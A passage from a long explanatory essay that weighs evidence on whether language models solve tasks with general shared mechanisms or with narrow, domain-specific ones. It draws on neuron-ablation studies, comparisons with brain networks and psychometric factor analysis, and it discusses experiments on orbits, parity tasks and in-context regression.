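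GPT-2's neurons still grouped by domain to some extent. Overlap within domains was 2.67 times as high as overlap between them, compared with 3.5 to 5.9 times in the large models. Without the language tasks, the ratio fell to 1.57 and was only borderline significant. So the prompts and the method don't produce the full pattern by themselves. But GPT-2 hardly distinguishes the two prompts in a reasoning pair, so the scores have little to measure. A larger model might distinguish them by using detailed knowledge of materials or emotions, and its neurons could then group by subject even if it didn't use a distinct kind of reasoning for each.

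Han and colleagues also tried to reproduce the groups from the text of the prompts alone. They compared each grouping with the four domains on a scale where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is what chance would give. Neuron overlap scored 0.78. The best measure of text similarity, which used a network that represents the meanings of whole sentences, scored 0.39, and simple word counts scored 0.12. Tasks in the same domain still had more neurons in common after Han and colleagues controlled for prompt similarity. But the estimated effect of sharing a domain was 0.14 when they measured that similarity by whole-sentence meaning, compared with 0.38 to 0.47 for the three cruder measures. A good part of the grouping is therefore hard to separate from what the prompts are about.

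The format of the tasks could also contribute. Seven of the nine physical tasks give two solved examples and then ask for a one-word label such as "floats" or "sinks", and three of the social tasks have a similar form. If the model has neurons that turn a judgement about a scene into one of two labels, they would raise overlap among the physical tasks and help explain why physical reasoning overlaps the most with other domains.

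### The comparison with the human brain

Han and colleagues took their four domains from neuroscience, where studies using brain scans have linked language, formal reasoning, reasoning about other minds and intuitive physics to different networks in the human brain. Since the tasks fall into similar groups in language models, Han and colleagues suggest that this organisation may be a general property of intelligent systems. They compare it to the separate evolution of wings in bats and birds.

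Language models learn from text that people wrote, so they don't develop independently of people. If people tend to write about physics, feelings and arithmetic separately, a model could pick up those divisions from the text.

The number four was also partly chosen in advance, because Han and colleagues set their clustering method to produce four groups and then checked how well these matched the domains. A match of 0.78 is good, but they don't report whether three groups or seven would have described the neurons better. They also note that many of the tasks have never been tested in a brain scanner, so they assigned those tasks to brain networks based on what each network is known to do.

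The match with the brain is doubtful in two respects. Han and colleagues pair formal reasoning with the brain's multiple demand network, which supports executive control in many kinds of demanding task. A close counterpart in a language model should presumably help with hard physical and social problems too, but interfering with the formal-reasoning neurons lowered performance in the other domains by only 3.0 points. Hanna and colleagues describe the human language network as responding to both grammar and word meaning, without separate regions for each. In the models they studied, the circuits for even two grammar tasks had little in common.

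Methods from neuroscience don't always transfer well to language models either. Researchers find the language network in people by comparing brain activity during sentences with activity during lists of non-words. Other researchers have looked for language neurons in models the same way and then set those neurons to zero. Hanna and colleagues object that some neurons are up to 20 times as active as others in their layer. Such neurons are likely to show large differences in any comparison. Disturbing them can also ruin the model's performance in general, so worse performance on language would be weak evidence that they are specific to language.

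The comparison is more useful for the narrower question of whether specialisation depends on energy costs. One explanation of specialisation in the brain is that it saves energy, because only a few cells need to be active at a time. A language model's neurons specialise even though nothing in its training penalises using more of them, so energy costs can't be necessary for specialisation. Han and colleagues suspect that interference between different computations is the cause.

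### Dissociability and encapsulation

Of Fodor's nine marks of a module, these experiments mainly test characteristic breakdown, or dissociability. The best evidence is for language. Interfering with language neurons lowered scores on other language tasks by 20.4 points and scores in other domains by less than half a point, while interfering with neurons from other domains lowered language scores by only 0.4 points. Neuropsychologists call this pattern a double dissociation when they find it in patients. In a free-writing example, Han and colleagues asked Qwen2.5-32B how days in a hot car would affect a rubber band. With the top 5% of language neurons set to zero, the model made grammatical errors but got the physics right. It wrote grammatical sentences but got the physics wrong when the top 5% of physical-reasoning neurons were set to zero instead.

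Carruthers's thinnest definition of a module requires that a system be dissociable and that its inner workings be hidden from other systems. Nobody tested the second condition here. Neurons for all four domains occupy the same layers, whereas Fodor's modules each have their own region. The results bear on domain specificity, but they can't distinguish a mechanism that reasons only about physical objects from a store of knowledge about them that a general mechanism uses. Samuels faced the same difficulty with evidence from patients.

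Encapsulation, which Fodor considered the most important mark, remains untested. Switching a system off shows which tasks need it, but not what information it can use. To test that, researchers would have to leave the neurons alone and vary the information in the prompt. For example, one of Han and colleagues' physical problems is whether a hollow rubber duck will float. A prompt could have two people disagree about whether the duck is hollow or full of lead, and make clear that one of them always lies. If the neurons that normally favour "floats" responded to which person was the liar, the physical system would be using the result of social reasoning and so would not be encapsulated from it.

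## What test scores and failures across tasks can show

Researchers can trace circuits only in models whose weights they have, which excludes most of the strongest ones, but they can test almost any model. A single right answer reveals little about the mechanism behind it, though patterns across many scores might reveal more. Psychologists have argued from such patterns for over a century.

### Why abilities go together in people

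In 1904, the psychologist Charles Spearman observed that people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, even when the tests seem to have little in common. Psychologists call this the positive manifold. *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (Ilić and Gignac, 2023) reports an average correlation between tests of about 0.45 to 0.50, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. Spearman proposed that one underlying quantity, general intelligence or *g*, contributes to every score. Factor analysis, a method for finding hidden quantities that could explain a set of correlations, typically finds a general factor that accounts for 40–50% of the differences in people's scores.

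The positive manifold is some evidence against massive modularity. If separate modules handled faces, grammar and arithmetic, a person with a good face module would not be especially likely to have a good grammar module. *Neural reuse and human individual differences* (Rabaglia and Marcus, 2010) uses the positive manifold to argue for Anderson's view that many tasks reuse the same brain regions. *What can individual differences tell us about the specialization of function?* (Rabaglia, Marcus and Lane, 2011) attributes the correlations largely to overlap between the regions that different tasks use. Such overlap is evidence against modules that each have their own brain tissue, but not against modules that share parts, which Carruthers allows. Separate modules could also produce correlated scores if something affected the whole brain, such as illness or poor nutrition in childhood.

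### One number for many benchmarks

Language models show an even stronger positive manifold. Ilić and Gignac took the scores of 591 models on 12 tests of knowledge, reading, mathematics and everyday reasoning. All the correlations were positive, with an average of 0.73, and a general factor accounted for 66% of the differences between models. Two newer analyses put the figure higher. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* reports a single factor for 156 models, and Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, used a related method, principal component analysis, on 19 models with complete scores:

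| Analysis | Models | Tests | Share of differences explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | 66% |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) | 156 | 10 | 75% |
| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | 90% |

The research group Epoch AI relies on this regularity for its Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines 41 benchmarks into a single scale. Across 17 benchmarks, Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs of benchmarks. The median was 0.79 for pairs in the same category, such as mathematics, and 0.68 for pairs in different categories. So a model's rank in one subject is a good guide to its rank in another.

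The comparison with people somewhat favors the models. Ilić and Gignac point out that their tests were long and very reliable, and random error in a short test weakens its correlations. For the six tests with 52 or fewer questions, the average correlation was 0.63. None of the 12 tests covered spatial ability, which is standard in human test batteries. Some tests were also near duplicates, with correlations of 0.98 or 0.99.

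Differences in model release dates also inflate the figures. Epoch AI warns that benchmarks correlate more strongly when they cover a wide range of release dates, because models released years apart differ on almost any task. When Krakauer removed each test's trend over time, the share explained by the main component fell from 90% to 77%.

Studies also disagree about whether one factor is enough. The *ADELE technical blog*, about a method for evaluating AI systems, lists analyses that found one, two or three factors, and attributes the disagreement partly to the changing population of models. Removing a general factor can make the remaining correlations between tests negative even without trade-offs between specialised abilities. This weakens Krakauer's argument that the general factor conceals such trade-offs, which relies on seven of the ten correlations between his five tests being negative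 after he removed it. The tests have nearly equal weight in that factor, so what is left of each model's scores must add up to about zero. The remaining correlations must then average about −0.25, and his averaged −0.24.

### Thomson's model: a general factor from many small abilities

Even a perfectly clear general factor wouldn't prove that there is a general mechanism. *A New Lease of Life for Thomson's Bonds Model of Intelligence* (Bartholomew, Deary and Lawn, 2009) recounts that the psychologist Godfrey Thomson had realised by 1914 that Spearman's data did not require Spearman's interpretation. In *A Hierarchy without a General Factor* (1916), Thomson constructed a table of correlations for ten imaginary tests that had the pattern Spearman expected, although no factor was common to all ten.

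A simplified version of his model shows why. Suppose a mind has $N$ small abilities, which vary independently from person to person and all count equally. One test draws at random on a fraction $p$ of them, another on a fraction $q$, and a person's score is the sum of the abilities that the test draws on. If each ability has a variance of 1, the scores have variances of $pN$ and $qN$. Only shared abilities make the scores vary together, and the expected number of shared abilities is $pqN$, so this is also the expected covariance. The correlation is the covariance divided by the square root of the product of the variances:

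$$r=\frac{pqN}{\sqrt{pN\cdot qN}}=\sqrt{pq}$$

If one test draws at random on 800 of 1,000 abilities and another draws on 450, they should share about 360. The correlation between their scores is the number of shared abilities divided by the square root of 800 × 450, which gives 360/600, or 0.6. If both tests draw on half the abilities, the correlation is 0.5, which is close to the average correlation between tests in humans.

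Factor analysis can't distinguish this mind from Spearman's. In a model with one general factor, the correlation between two tests is the product of their loadings, where a loading is the correlation between a test and the factor. Thomson's result has the same form, because $\sqrt{pq}=\sqrt p\times\sqrt q$. The analysis will therefore find a general factor with loadings of $\sqrt p$ and $\sqrt q$, even though the mind has only many small abilities. In his notes *The Thomson Ability-Sampling Model*, the statistician Cosma Shalizi suggests that the model Rabaglia, Marcus and Lane used is a variant of Thomson's, with numbers better informed by anatomy.

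Thomson's abilities are small, but they would have to be widely used to produce Ilić and Gignac's 66%. The share of the differences that the factor explains is the square of the loading, which is $p$. Each test would therefore have to draw on about two-thirds of the abilities, and the average ability would serve about two-thirds of the tests. That would make the abilities more like Claude 3.5 Haiku's feature for adding 6 and 9 than like a rule that works in only one kind of problem.

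Language models probably do not share parts across tasks on that scale. In Thomson's model, the correlation between two tests that draw on equal numbers of abilities is the proportion of abilities they share. Han and colleagues found that two typical tasks from different domains share only about 6% of their most important neurons, which would give a correlation of about 0.06. The comparison is rough because benchmarks are broader than those tasks and less influential neurons overlap more. Still, something besides shared parts probably contributes to correlations of around 0.7.

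### Bigger models are better at everything

Scores on different tasks could rise and fall together simply because models differ in size and training. The three-adder model, for example, has unconnected adders for digits, words and code, and more training improves all three. If twenty developers each trained a version and spent different amounts on training, scores in the three formats would be correlated across the versions, even though no version contains a shared adder.

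To put numbers on this, let a model's score on test $j$ be $t+e_j$, where $t$ reflects its overall training and $e_j$ is peculiar to the test. If nothing else connects the tests, the correlation between any two of them is

$$r=\frac{\operatorname{var}(t)}{\operatorname{var}(t)+\operatorname{var}(e)}$$

With variances of 7 and 3, it is 0.7, and the mechanisms could be completely separate.

Ilić and Gignac found a correlation of 0.54 between the general factor and the number of parameters. If the relationship were linear, size would explain only 29% of the variance in the factor (0.54 squared). It isn't quite linear, since the gains were steepest below about 10 billion parameters. But size is only one part of training. Models of the same size can differ greatly in the amount and quality of their training text, and Krakauer's correction for release date doesn't remove those differences either.

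A correlation across models is about why some models are better than others, but the dispute is about the mechanisms inside each model. Ablation avoids this problem because it switches off part of a single model, while the model's size and training data stay the same.

### Easy questions that models sometimes get wrong

Models can fail in odd ways even when their test scores are highly correlated. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) collects 544 questions that most people find easy. One shows a neon sign and asks for the colour of the third letter in each word. The questions come in 136 families of four. Questions in the same family require the same skill but differ in details such as names, layout or the order of clauses. Kelly and colleagues put each question to 18 models six times, without tools.

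They report how often a single answer is right and how likely a model is to get a whole family right four times over, which takes 16 correct answers. The last column below is a calculation of what the second figure would be if every answer had the same independent chance of being right:

| Model | Single answer right | All 16 answers right | Expected from independent errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% | 70% |
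| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 80.5% | 49% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 73.7% | 34% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 18.6% | 0.2% |

The top five models average 85.8% on the stricter measure. Some of the drop is expected, because a model has sixteen chances to make a mistake instead of one. But the models score much higher than they would if their errors were independent, so their mistakes must be concentrated on particular questions. This is clearest for GPT-6.2 Astra, which answered 97.5% of questions correctly in all four attempts and 97.9% in at least one, so it got almost every question either right every time or wrong every time.

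A model's failure on one question only weakly predicts failure on the others in the family. Gemini 4 Carbon had a 93.8% chance of answering a given question correctly four times in a row. If its results on the four questions in a family were independent, it would meet that standard on all four in 77.4% of families (0.938⁴). The actual figure was 80.5%. Among the 12 best models, 61–85% of the families with any failure had failures on only one of the four questions.

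### Do these failures reveal narrow rules?

A model should get all four variants right if it has one reliable procedure for the skill, and all four wrong if it lacks the skill. Passing three and failing one looks like the result of narrow rules that don't cover the failed variant. This pattern would also fit Rai and colleagues' finding that a model can use different circuits for variants of one task.

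Some of the mistakes do look like this. In 8% of wrong answers, the model solved the well-known version of a puzzle, or accepted a false premise, and missed the detail that had changed. A rule triggered by the familiar wording would cause these mistakes. But the model might also have a general method that would solve the altered puzzle and fail to apply it, just as an unfamiliar format can fail to activate Llama's arithmetic neurons.

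Another language model attributed 73% of the wrong answers to a more ordinary cause, errors of visual perception such as misjudging where an arrow points or miscounting objects. Partly hidden or overlapping objects played a part in 16% of the failures. Even a fully general counting procedure will give the wrong total if the model sees two overlapping keys as one. Similarly, the one-adder model with a faulty converter fails in one format although its adder works correctly.

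Different models also tend to fail on the same variant. In one family of four spatial reasoning questions, 15 of the 18 models got the same question wrong. That question accounted for 78 failed answers, compared with 11 for the other three combined. If each model had its own patchwork of rules, we would expect different models to fail on different questions, unless similar training data had given them similar rules. But the question may also be harder to see or parse than it looks, which would explain the shared failures at least as well.

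Noise accounts for another part of the shortfall on the strict measure. Averaged over the models, about half of the shortfall came from questions that a model got right on some tries and wrong on others. Of 303 counting errors, 173 were near misses, as one would expect if the model used a general procedure and occasionally made a small mistake in carrying it out. Smaller models also made errors on simple text procedures. In 42 of these 132 errors, the model worked out the right result step by step and then wrote a different final answer.

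Letting a model reason for longer helps separate some of these explanations. When Kelly and colleagues raised Gemini 4 Carbon's reasoning effort from low to high, its score on the strict measure rose from 55.1% to 97.5% for mathematical and symbolic questions, but only from 66.8% to 69.9% for vision. The model evidently had what it needed for the symbolic questions but often failed to use it at low effort. On the vision questions, longer reasoning did little to correct errors in how the model had perceived the image.

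The exam can't show how common any of this is in ordinary use. Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one earlier model had got wrong. This favours questions that are difficult in some peculiar way, and may make families look less unified than they are. People aren't perfectly consistent either. Individual testers, each with one attempt, got 9% of the final set's original questions wrong, and we don't conclude from this that people lack a general ability to count.

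### Has a model of orbits learned the law of gravity?

A more direct way to test whether a model has learned a general law is to teach it something new that follows from that law. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) calls this an inductive-bias probe. A model's inductive bias is its tendency to generalise in one way rather than another when the examples fit several patterns. If a model has learned Newton's laws, it should need only a few examples of a quantity that depends on mass, distance and velocity to extend the pattern sensibly.

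A transformer with 109 million parameters, trained on 10 million simulated solar systems, predicted planets' positions almost perfectly ($R^2$ above 0.9999). Researchers then trained 100 copies of it, each on a small dataset of a different quantity calculated from the Newtonian state of the system. The copies often gave similar predictions for planets in very different states, and different predictions for planets in similar states.

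Vafa and colleagues also trained the model to predict the strength of the gravitational force, which obeys

$$F\propto\frac{m_1m_2}{r^2}$$

where $m_1$ and $m_2$ are the masses and $r$ is the distance between them. They used a program that searches for a formula to fit a set of numbers, and ran it on the model's predictions for five samples of solar systems. It returned five different formulas, all nonsensical. One was $F\propto\cos(\cos(2.19\,m_1))$, which ignores distance altogether. When they gave a simple predictor the true masses, positions and velocities, the same procedure recovered Newton's law all five times.

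The result shows that accurate predictions of orbits did not give the model a law of force that it could readily use. The experiment does not support their stronger conclusion, that the model behaves as if it constructs a different law for each sample. The five samples were random draws from the predictions of one fine-tuned model, and a search program that has to fit a messy function with a short formula may well return a different formula each time.

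The same method gave more mixed results for Othello. Vafa and colleagues labelled each board position 0 or 1 at random and trained a transformer on 100 examples. A model that relies on the board position should give the same label to different sequences of moves that lead to the same position. A transformer already trained to predict moves did no better at this than one without that training. It tended to confuse positions that allow the same legal moves, because predicting moves had only required it to distinguish positions by their legal moves. The earlier training did help with other questions about the board. After further training to say which colour had more discs, the transformer that had learned to predict moves was right 95.6% of the time, compared with 75.4% for the other. So it had learned something about the board that carried over to a new task.

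Vafa and colleagues also tested o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, three language models from 2025. They gave each model a planet's positions at 450 moments and the force at ten of them, without saying that these values were forces, and asked it to predict the rest. Most of the predictions were poor. Newton's law was certainly in the models' training data, so they failed because they did not recognise that it applied. The test was small, with five solar systems per model, and is dated because it included no newer models.

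### A general method that is not Newton's

A model can also fail Vafa and colleagues' test because it has learned a different general method. In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) first traced part of the failure to how the original model received its data. The model split each coordinate into 7,000 bins and treated every bin as a separate token, so neighbouring positions started out as unrelated as distant ones. Even after training on 20 billion tokens, its map of space was so distorted that a circular orbit came out as a blur. Without an accurate measure of distance, the model had little chance of finding a law that depends on it.

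Liu and colleagues then trained small transformers on continuous coordinates, with some noise added so that the models learned to recover from their own errors. They looked for two kinds of quantity in the models' activity: gravitational force, and the dimensions of the ellipse that the planet follows. What they found depended on how many past positions the model could see:

| Past positions visible | Fit for force ($R^2$) | Fit for the ellipse ($R^2$) |
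|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 | about 0.9 | 0.998 |

With two positions, the model seems to calculate the force and work out the next step, as Newton would. With a hundred, it seems to fit an ellipse to the path so far and continue the curve, as the astronomer Johannes Kepler might have. The ellipse model predicted orbits more accurately because it was less sensitive to noise.

These results come from a simpler problem than Vafa and colleagues', with one planet and a sun of fixed mass. Finding a quantity in a model's activity also doesn't prove that the model uses it. But the results show why failing a test of Newton's law is weak evidence for a collection of narrow rules. Fitting an ellipse works for every orbit in the training data, so it is general across orbits, but it would help little in calculating force.

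## When training produces general solutions and when narrow ones

The small orbit models learned different methods depending on one setting, the number of past positions they received as input. Researchers can't tell from studying finished models why training led to one mechanism and not another. If they train their own, they can vary one condition at a time and see which solution results, although these models are usually small and the tasks artificial.

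### A long list of skills in order of use

As language models grow, their average prediction error falls smoothly, but particular abilities often appear suddenly. Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, explained both facts by supposing that a model's ability consists of discrete pieces, which they called quanta. A quantum might retrieve one fact or carry out an algorithm, and a model has either learned it or not. Some quanta help predict text more often than others, and a well-trained model learns the most useful ones first.

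They assumed that the $k$-th most common skill is needed with frequency

$$p_k=\frac{k^{-(\alpha+1)}}{\zeta(\alpha+1)}$$

where $\zeta(\alpha+1)$ is the constant that makes the frequencies add up to 1. Suppose that each prediction needs one skill, and that lacking it always adds the same amount $d$ to the loss. A model with the $n$ most common skills then pays $d$ whenever a prediction needs any of the others. Replacing the sum over those skills by an integral gives

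$$L_n-L_\infty=d\sum_{k>n}p_k\approx\frac{d}{\zeta(\alpha+1)}\int_n^\infty k^{-(\alpha+1)}\,dk=\frac{d}{\alpha\,\zeta(\alpha+1)}\,n^{-\alpha}$$

Here $L_\infty$ is the loss that would remain if the model had every skill. With $\alpha=1$, 61% of predictions need the most common skill, 15% need the second most common, and 0.6% need the tenth. A model with the ten most common skills lacks the right one for 5.8% of predictions, and a model with the hundred most common lacks it for 0.6%.

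The fall is much slower in language models. Michaud and colleagues measured an exponent of about 0.083 for model size in the Pythia family. If every skill takes up the same number of parameters, that exponent is also $\alpha$, and halving the excess loss would require about 4,200 times as many skills. Even a model with the million most common skills would lack the right one for about 30% of predictions. On these assumptions, a larger model mostly gains rarely used skills.

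The amount of training data also limits how many skills a model can learn, because the model presumably needs some minimum number of examples of each. With $\alpha=1$, the thousandth skill is a hundred times rarer than the hundredth, so learning ten times as many skills takes a hundred times as much text. This should favour shared mechanisms. Suppose learning to add takes 100 examples and the training text has 20 sums in each of ten formats. A shared adder would get 200 examples, which is enough, while a separate adder for each format would get only 20.

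A quantum can be narrow or general. An induction head would be a very common quantum, and knowing the capital of Peru would be a rare one. But a common quantum isn't necessarily general, since some narrow skills, such as closing a bracket, are constantly needed to predict text.

Michaud and colleagues showed that the theory can work on an artificial problem with 500 subtasks. Each subtask is to determine whether three particular bits out of 100 contain an odd or even number of ones (their parity). Small networks learned each subtask abruptly, roughly in order of frequency, and these jumps averaged out to a smooth power law.

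Language models fitted less neatly. The largest of the seven Pythia models was off the curve. For some tokens, the loss fell suddenly at one model size, as if the prediction depended on a single skill, but for most tokens it fell at several sizes. The theory can explain this by assuming that most predictions use several skills. But many small jumps then look much like gradual improvement, which makes the central claim hard to test.

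Researchers still build on the theory. *Olmo Hybrid* (2026) uses it to explain why a more expressive architecture should learn more from the same training budget, and *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) uses it to derive how model size and the amount of distinct text jointly limit performance. Both derivations assume that skills are discrete, so neither tests whether they are. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) reports that the theory predicts the effect of model size well but usually underestimates how quickly loss falls during training.

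A smooth power law can also arise without discrete skills. Liu, in *Neural Scaling Laws Trilogy*, attributes part of the loss to interference between features in superposition, which shrinks in proportion to $1/m$ as the model's width $m$ grows. A smooth power law is therefore weak evidence that a model is made of separate skills.

### Skills that depend on simpler skills

The 2023 theory treats skills as independent, but some skills depend on others, as calculus depends on arithmetic. Michaud and Tegmark, who helped develop the theory, addressed this with Parker-Sartori in *On the creation of narrow AI* (2025). They devised a problem called compositional multitask sparse parity, in which some skills are combinations of others.

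Each input consists of control bits followed by task bits. Each control bit is assigned a fixed set of task bits, and no two sets overlap. The answer is the parity of all the task bits in the sets whose control bits are on. The main experiment used 64 task bits and four sets of four, so the composite skill, with all four control bits on, was to find the parity of 16 bits.

Of 40 networks trained on the four simple skills as well as the composite one, 27 learned the composite skill. None of the 40 networks trained only on the composite skill learned it, although they saw at least as many composite examples.

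This is probably because a network that uses only 15 of the 16 relevant bits predicts parity no better than chance, so it gets hardly any signal that it is close. There are about 490 trillion ways to choose 16 bits out of 64, but only 635,376 ways to choose four. A network that has already learned the four small parities can treat them as four new bits and find the parity of those.

Depth also helped, as one would expect if later layers combine the results of earlier ones. With one hidden layer instead of two, 19 of 40 networks learned the composite skill, and they took much longer. But even these learned it faster than networks trained on composite examples alone, so the simple skills must also help in some other way.

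A model meant for one narrow job may therefore have to be trained on much more than that job. But Michaud and colleagues call their task "fairly contrived" and doubt that the effect is usually so strong. Most real skills do give partial credit. For example, a translator who knows half the words does better than one who knows none. Michaud and colleagues also point out that a self-driving car doesn't need to learn from a broad collection of text.

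Something similar may happen in real language models. *What Do Language Models Learn and When?* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tracked when models with 410 million to 13 billion parameters learned each of 91 tasks during training. The models learned copying first, then simple string operations, and learned multi-step arithmetic late. The order was similar across models, with an average rank correlation of 0.81. The models mostly learned composite tasks, such as turning "run" into "RUNNING", after the simpler tasks they combine.

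This is weaker evidence for dependence than the parity experiment, because nobody removed the simpler skills from the training data. Composite tasks would come later even without dependence, because Liu and colleagues counted a task as learned when accuracy passed a fixed level, such as 80%. A model that gets each of two steps right 80% of the time, independently, gets both right only 64% of the time. The consistent order also disappeared when they measured each task against the model's best score on it.

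### How many tasks it takes

*Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression* (Raventós, Paul and colleagues, 2023) studies a problem that could be solved in either a narrow or a general way, which neither parity experiment does. The researchers trained transformers on prompts with up to 16 examples of a linear relation, $y=w\cdot x$ plus noise, where $x$ and $w$ are lists of eight numbers. The weights $w$ define the task and never appear in the prompt, so the model has to infer them from the examples. The researchers drew $M$ sets of weights before training and used only those.

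A model can do well by memorising the $M$ tasks and averaging them, with more weight on those that fit the examples:

$$\hat w=\sum_{i=1}^{M}\pi_i\,w_i,\qquad \pi_i\propto\exp\Big(-\frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\sum_j (y_j-w_i\cdot x_j)^2\Big)$$

Here $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the noise. The general solution is ridge regression, a standard statistical method that calculates the weights from the examples alone:

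$$\hat w=(X^\top X+\sigma^2 I)^{-1}X^\top y$$

Each row of $X$ holds the input of one example, and $I$ is the identity matrix.

A case with a single weight shows the difference. Suppose the training tasks had slopes of 2 and 5, and a new prompt has a slope of 3, with every example at $x=1$, $y=3$. With $\sigma^2=0.25$, the memorising solution settles on 2 within a few examples and stays there. Ridge regression gives 2.82 after four examples and 2.95 after sixteen.

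The transformers switched from one solution to the other as $M$ grew. Below a threshold between 16,384 and 32,768 tasks, more training on the same tasks moved them towards memorising. Above it, more training moved them towards ridge regression, even though memorising would still have given a lower error on the training tasks. *Pretrain-Test Task Alignment Governs Generalization in In-Context Learning* (2025) found that the transition persists when the training tasks share some structure, and that it doesn't depend on which tasks are used for testing.

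When Raventós and colleagues increased the number of weights in each task from 8 to 32, the threshold rose only from about $2^{14}$ to $2^{16}$ tasks. It fell when they penalised the model's large weights more heavily during training. In their smaller transformer it was lower, between $2^{11}$ and $2^{12}$ tasks, and adding layers to that model raised it. A model with more capacity can evidently keep memorising at higher numbers of tasks.

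Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, described the choice as a trade-off between accuracy and complexity. In slightly simplified notation, the odds of the memorising solution after $N$ training steps are

$$\log\frac{P(\text{memorising})}{P(\text{general})}=\gamma N^{1-c}\,\Delta L-\Delta K$$

$\Delta L$ is how much lower the memorising solution's error is on the training tasks. $\Delta K$ is the penalty for its extra complexity, estimated from how much a compression program could shrink the code and data that each solution needs. The constants $\gamma$ and $c$ depend on the model and task.

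Early in training $N$ is small, so the simpler, general solution has the advantage. Later the difference in error can outweigh the difference in complexity. With made-up values of $c=0.5$, $\gamma\,\Delta L=0.1$ and $\Delta K=10$, the odds are even after 10,000 steps. Doubling $\Delta K$, as having more tasks to memorise might, moves that point to 40,000 steps. With three fitted constants, the formula predicted the behaviour of small transformers very closely on three kinds of problem.

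On this account, a model trained on many tasks may look permanently general only because nobody has trained it for long enough. Wurgaft and colleagues saw models slowly move towards memorising at high task diversity in one of their problems, contrary to what Raventós and colleagues had concluded from regression. Wider models also memorised more.

### A race between circuits

Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026), in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, looked inside the models and found two thresholds instead of one. They trained a two-layer transformer on sequences from $K$ different Markov chains, in which the probabilities of the next state depend only on the current state. Each chain had ten states and its own table of these probabilities.

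The general circuit, a kind of induction head, finds earlier occurrences of the current state and counts what came next, which works for any chain. The memorising circuit averages information about neighbouring pairs of states into a vector that identifies the chain, and a later MLP block supplies that chain's stored probabilities. Copying this vector from one sequence into another made the model predict according to the first sequence's chain.

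| Chains in training | What the model learns |
|---|---|
| Fewer than about 94 | It memorises the chains |
| About 94 to 7,000 | It finds the general solution first and memorises later |
| More than about 7,000 | It finds the general solution and keeps it |

The lower threshold comes from competition between two circuits. Suppose the model mixes their predictions, giving one a share $\vartheta$ and the other $1-\vartheta$. Training raises the share of whichever circuit currently gives the correct answer a higher probability, and a circuit with a larger share also receives a larger training signal. A small early lead can therefore determine which circuit dominates, even if the other would have been better in the end. Memorising takes longer when there are more chains, while the induction head forms at about the same time regardless of the number of chains.

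Gibson and colleagues tested this explanation by changing how quickly models developed each solution. Slowing only the general circuit's development roughly doubled the lower threshold. Telling the model which chain it was seeing, which speeds up memorising, raised the threshold tenfold. Of 64 models trained on 94 chains and differing only in their random starting point, some developed the general circuit early and the others never did. The same architecture and data can therefore produce either kind of mechanism.

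The upper threshold seems to come from capacity. In a simplified version of the memorising circuit, removing one layer from the part that turns the vector into probabilities lowered the threshold tenfold. The figure of 7,000 is an extrapolation from how long models took to start memorising, because training time is limited.

With enough chains and a large enough vector, the memorising circuit also learned to handle new chains. Its structure therefore doesn't force it to be narrow, and a researcher could not tell from a diagram of which parts are connected whether it had memorised its training tasks.

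### Fractured solutions and the order of learning

The skull networks also give reason to worry that training may never find the shared solution, even when the output is perfect. In addition to drawing individual neurons, Kumar and colleagues tested what happens when a single weight changes. In the evolved network, this could change how far the mouth opened without altering the rest of the skull, whereas in the network trained by gradient descent it distorted the picture with no recognisable pattern. They call the second network's representation entangled as well as fractured, because things that ought to vary separately affect each other.

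They suspect the order of learning is partly responsible. The evolved skull's ancestors were symmetrical long before they looked like faces, so later changes built on a shared design for both sides. Gradient descent instead trained its network on the finished picture from the start. They argue that a language model trains on arithmetic and calculus texts at the same time, and may develop makeshift arithmetic for calculus before its general arithmetic is good enough to use.

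But models can learn skills one after another even when they get the data for all of them together. The parity networks received simple and composite examples in equal numbers from the beginning, yet learned the simple skills first. The language models that Liu and colleagues followed also acquired skills in a fairly regular order. Neither study looked for duplicate mechanisms, so they don't rule out that makeshift arithmetic could still form during training.

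The evidence from language models themselves is thin. In all three attempts, GPT-3 correctly added 3 pencils, 2 pens and 4 erasers, but it answered 10 each time when asked about the same numbers of chickens, ducks and geese. Kumar and colleagues take this as clear evidence of separate procedures, but GPT-3 could also have had a shared procedure that the question about animals failed to activate. GPT-4 no longer made the mistake, perhaps because training had merged the procedures or only because it had covered more cases.

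A single picture is also about the least diverse training data possible, and in the regression and Markov experiments, general solutions are least likely when diversity is low. Kumar and colleagues suggest training one network on many skulls to see whether it discovers symmetry, but they haven't done so. They also think gradient descent may not be the cause. When earlier researchers used the same evolutionary algorithm to reproduce a fixed picture, the networks also came out larger than the originals, so aiming at a fixed target may matter more than the method.

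### How conflict creates specialised parts

Han and colleagues suspected that interference makes a language model's neurons specialise. A small extension of the earlier example with one shared weight shows how this can happen. Let task 1 require an output of 1 and task 2 an output of −1. Both use the weight $w$, and task 1 also has a weight $u$ of its own. The total error is

$$(w+u-1)^2+(w+1)^2$$

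If both weights start at zero, the two tasks push $w$ in opposite directions with equal force, so it doesn't move at first. Meanwhile, $u$ grows because neither task pushes against it. Training ends with $w=-1$, $u=2$ and no error, so the conflict has produced a specialised part. If both tasks instead require an output of 1, training ends with $w=1$ and $u=0$, and the shared weight alone produces both outputs.

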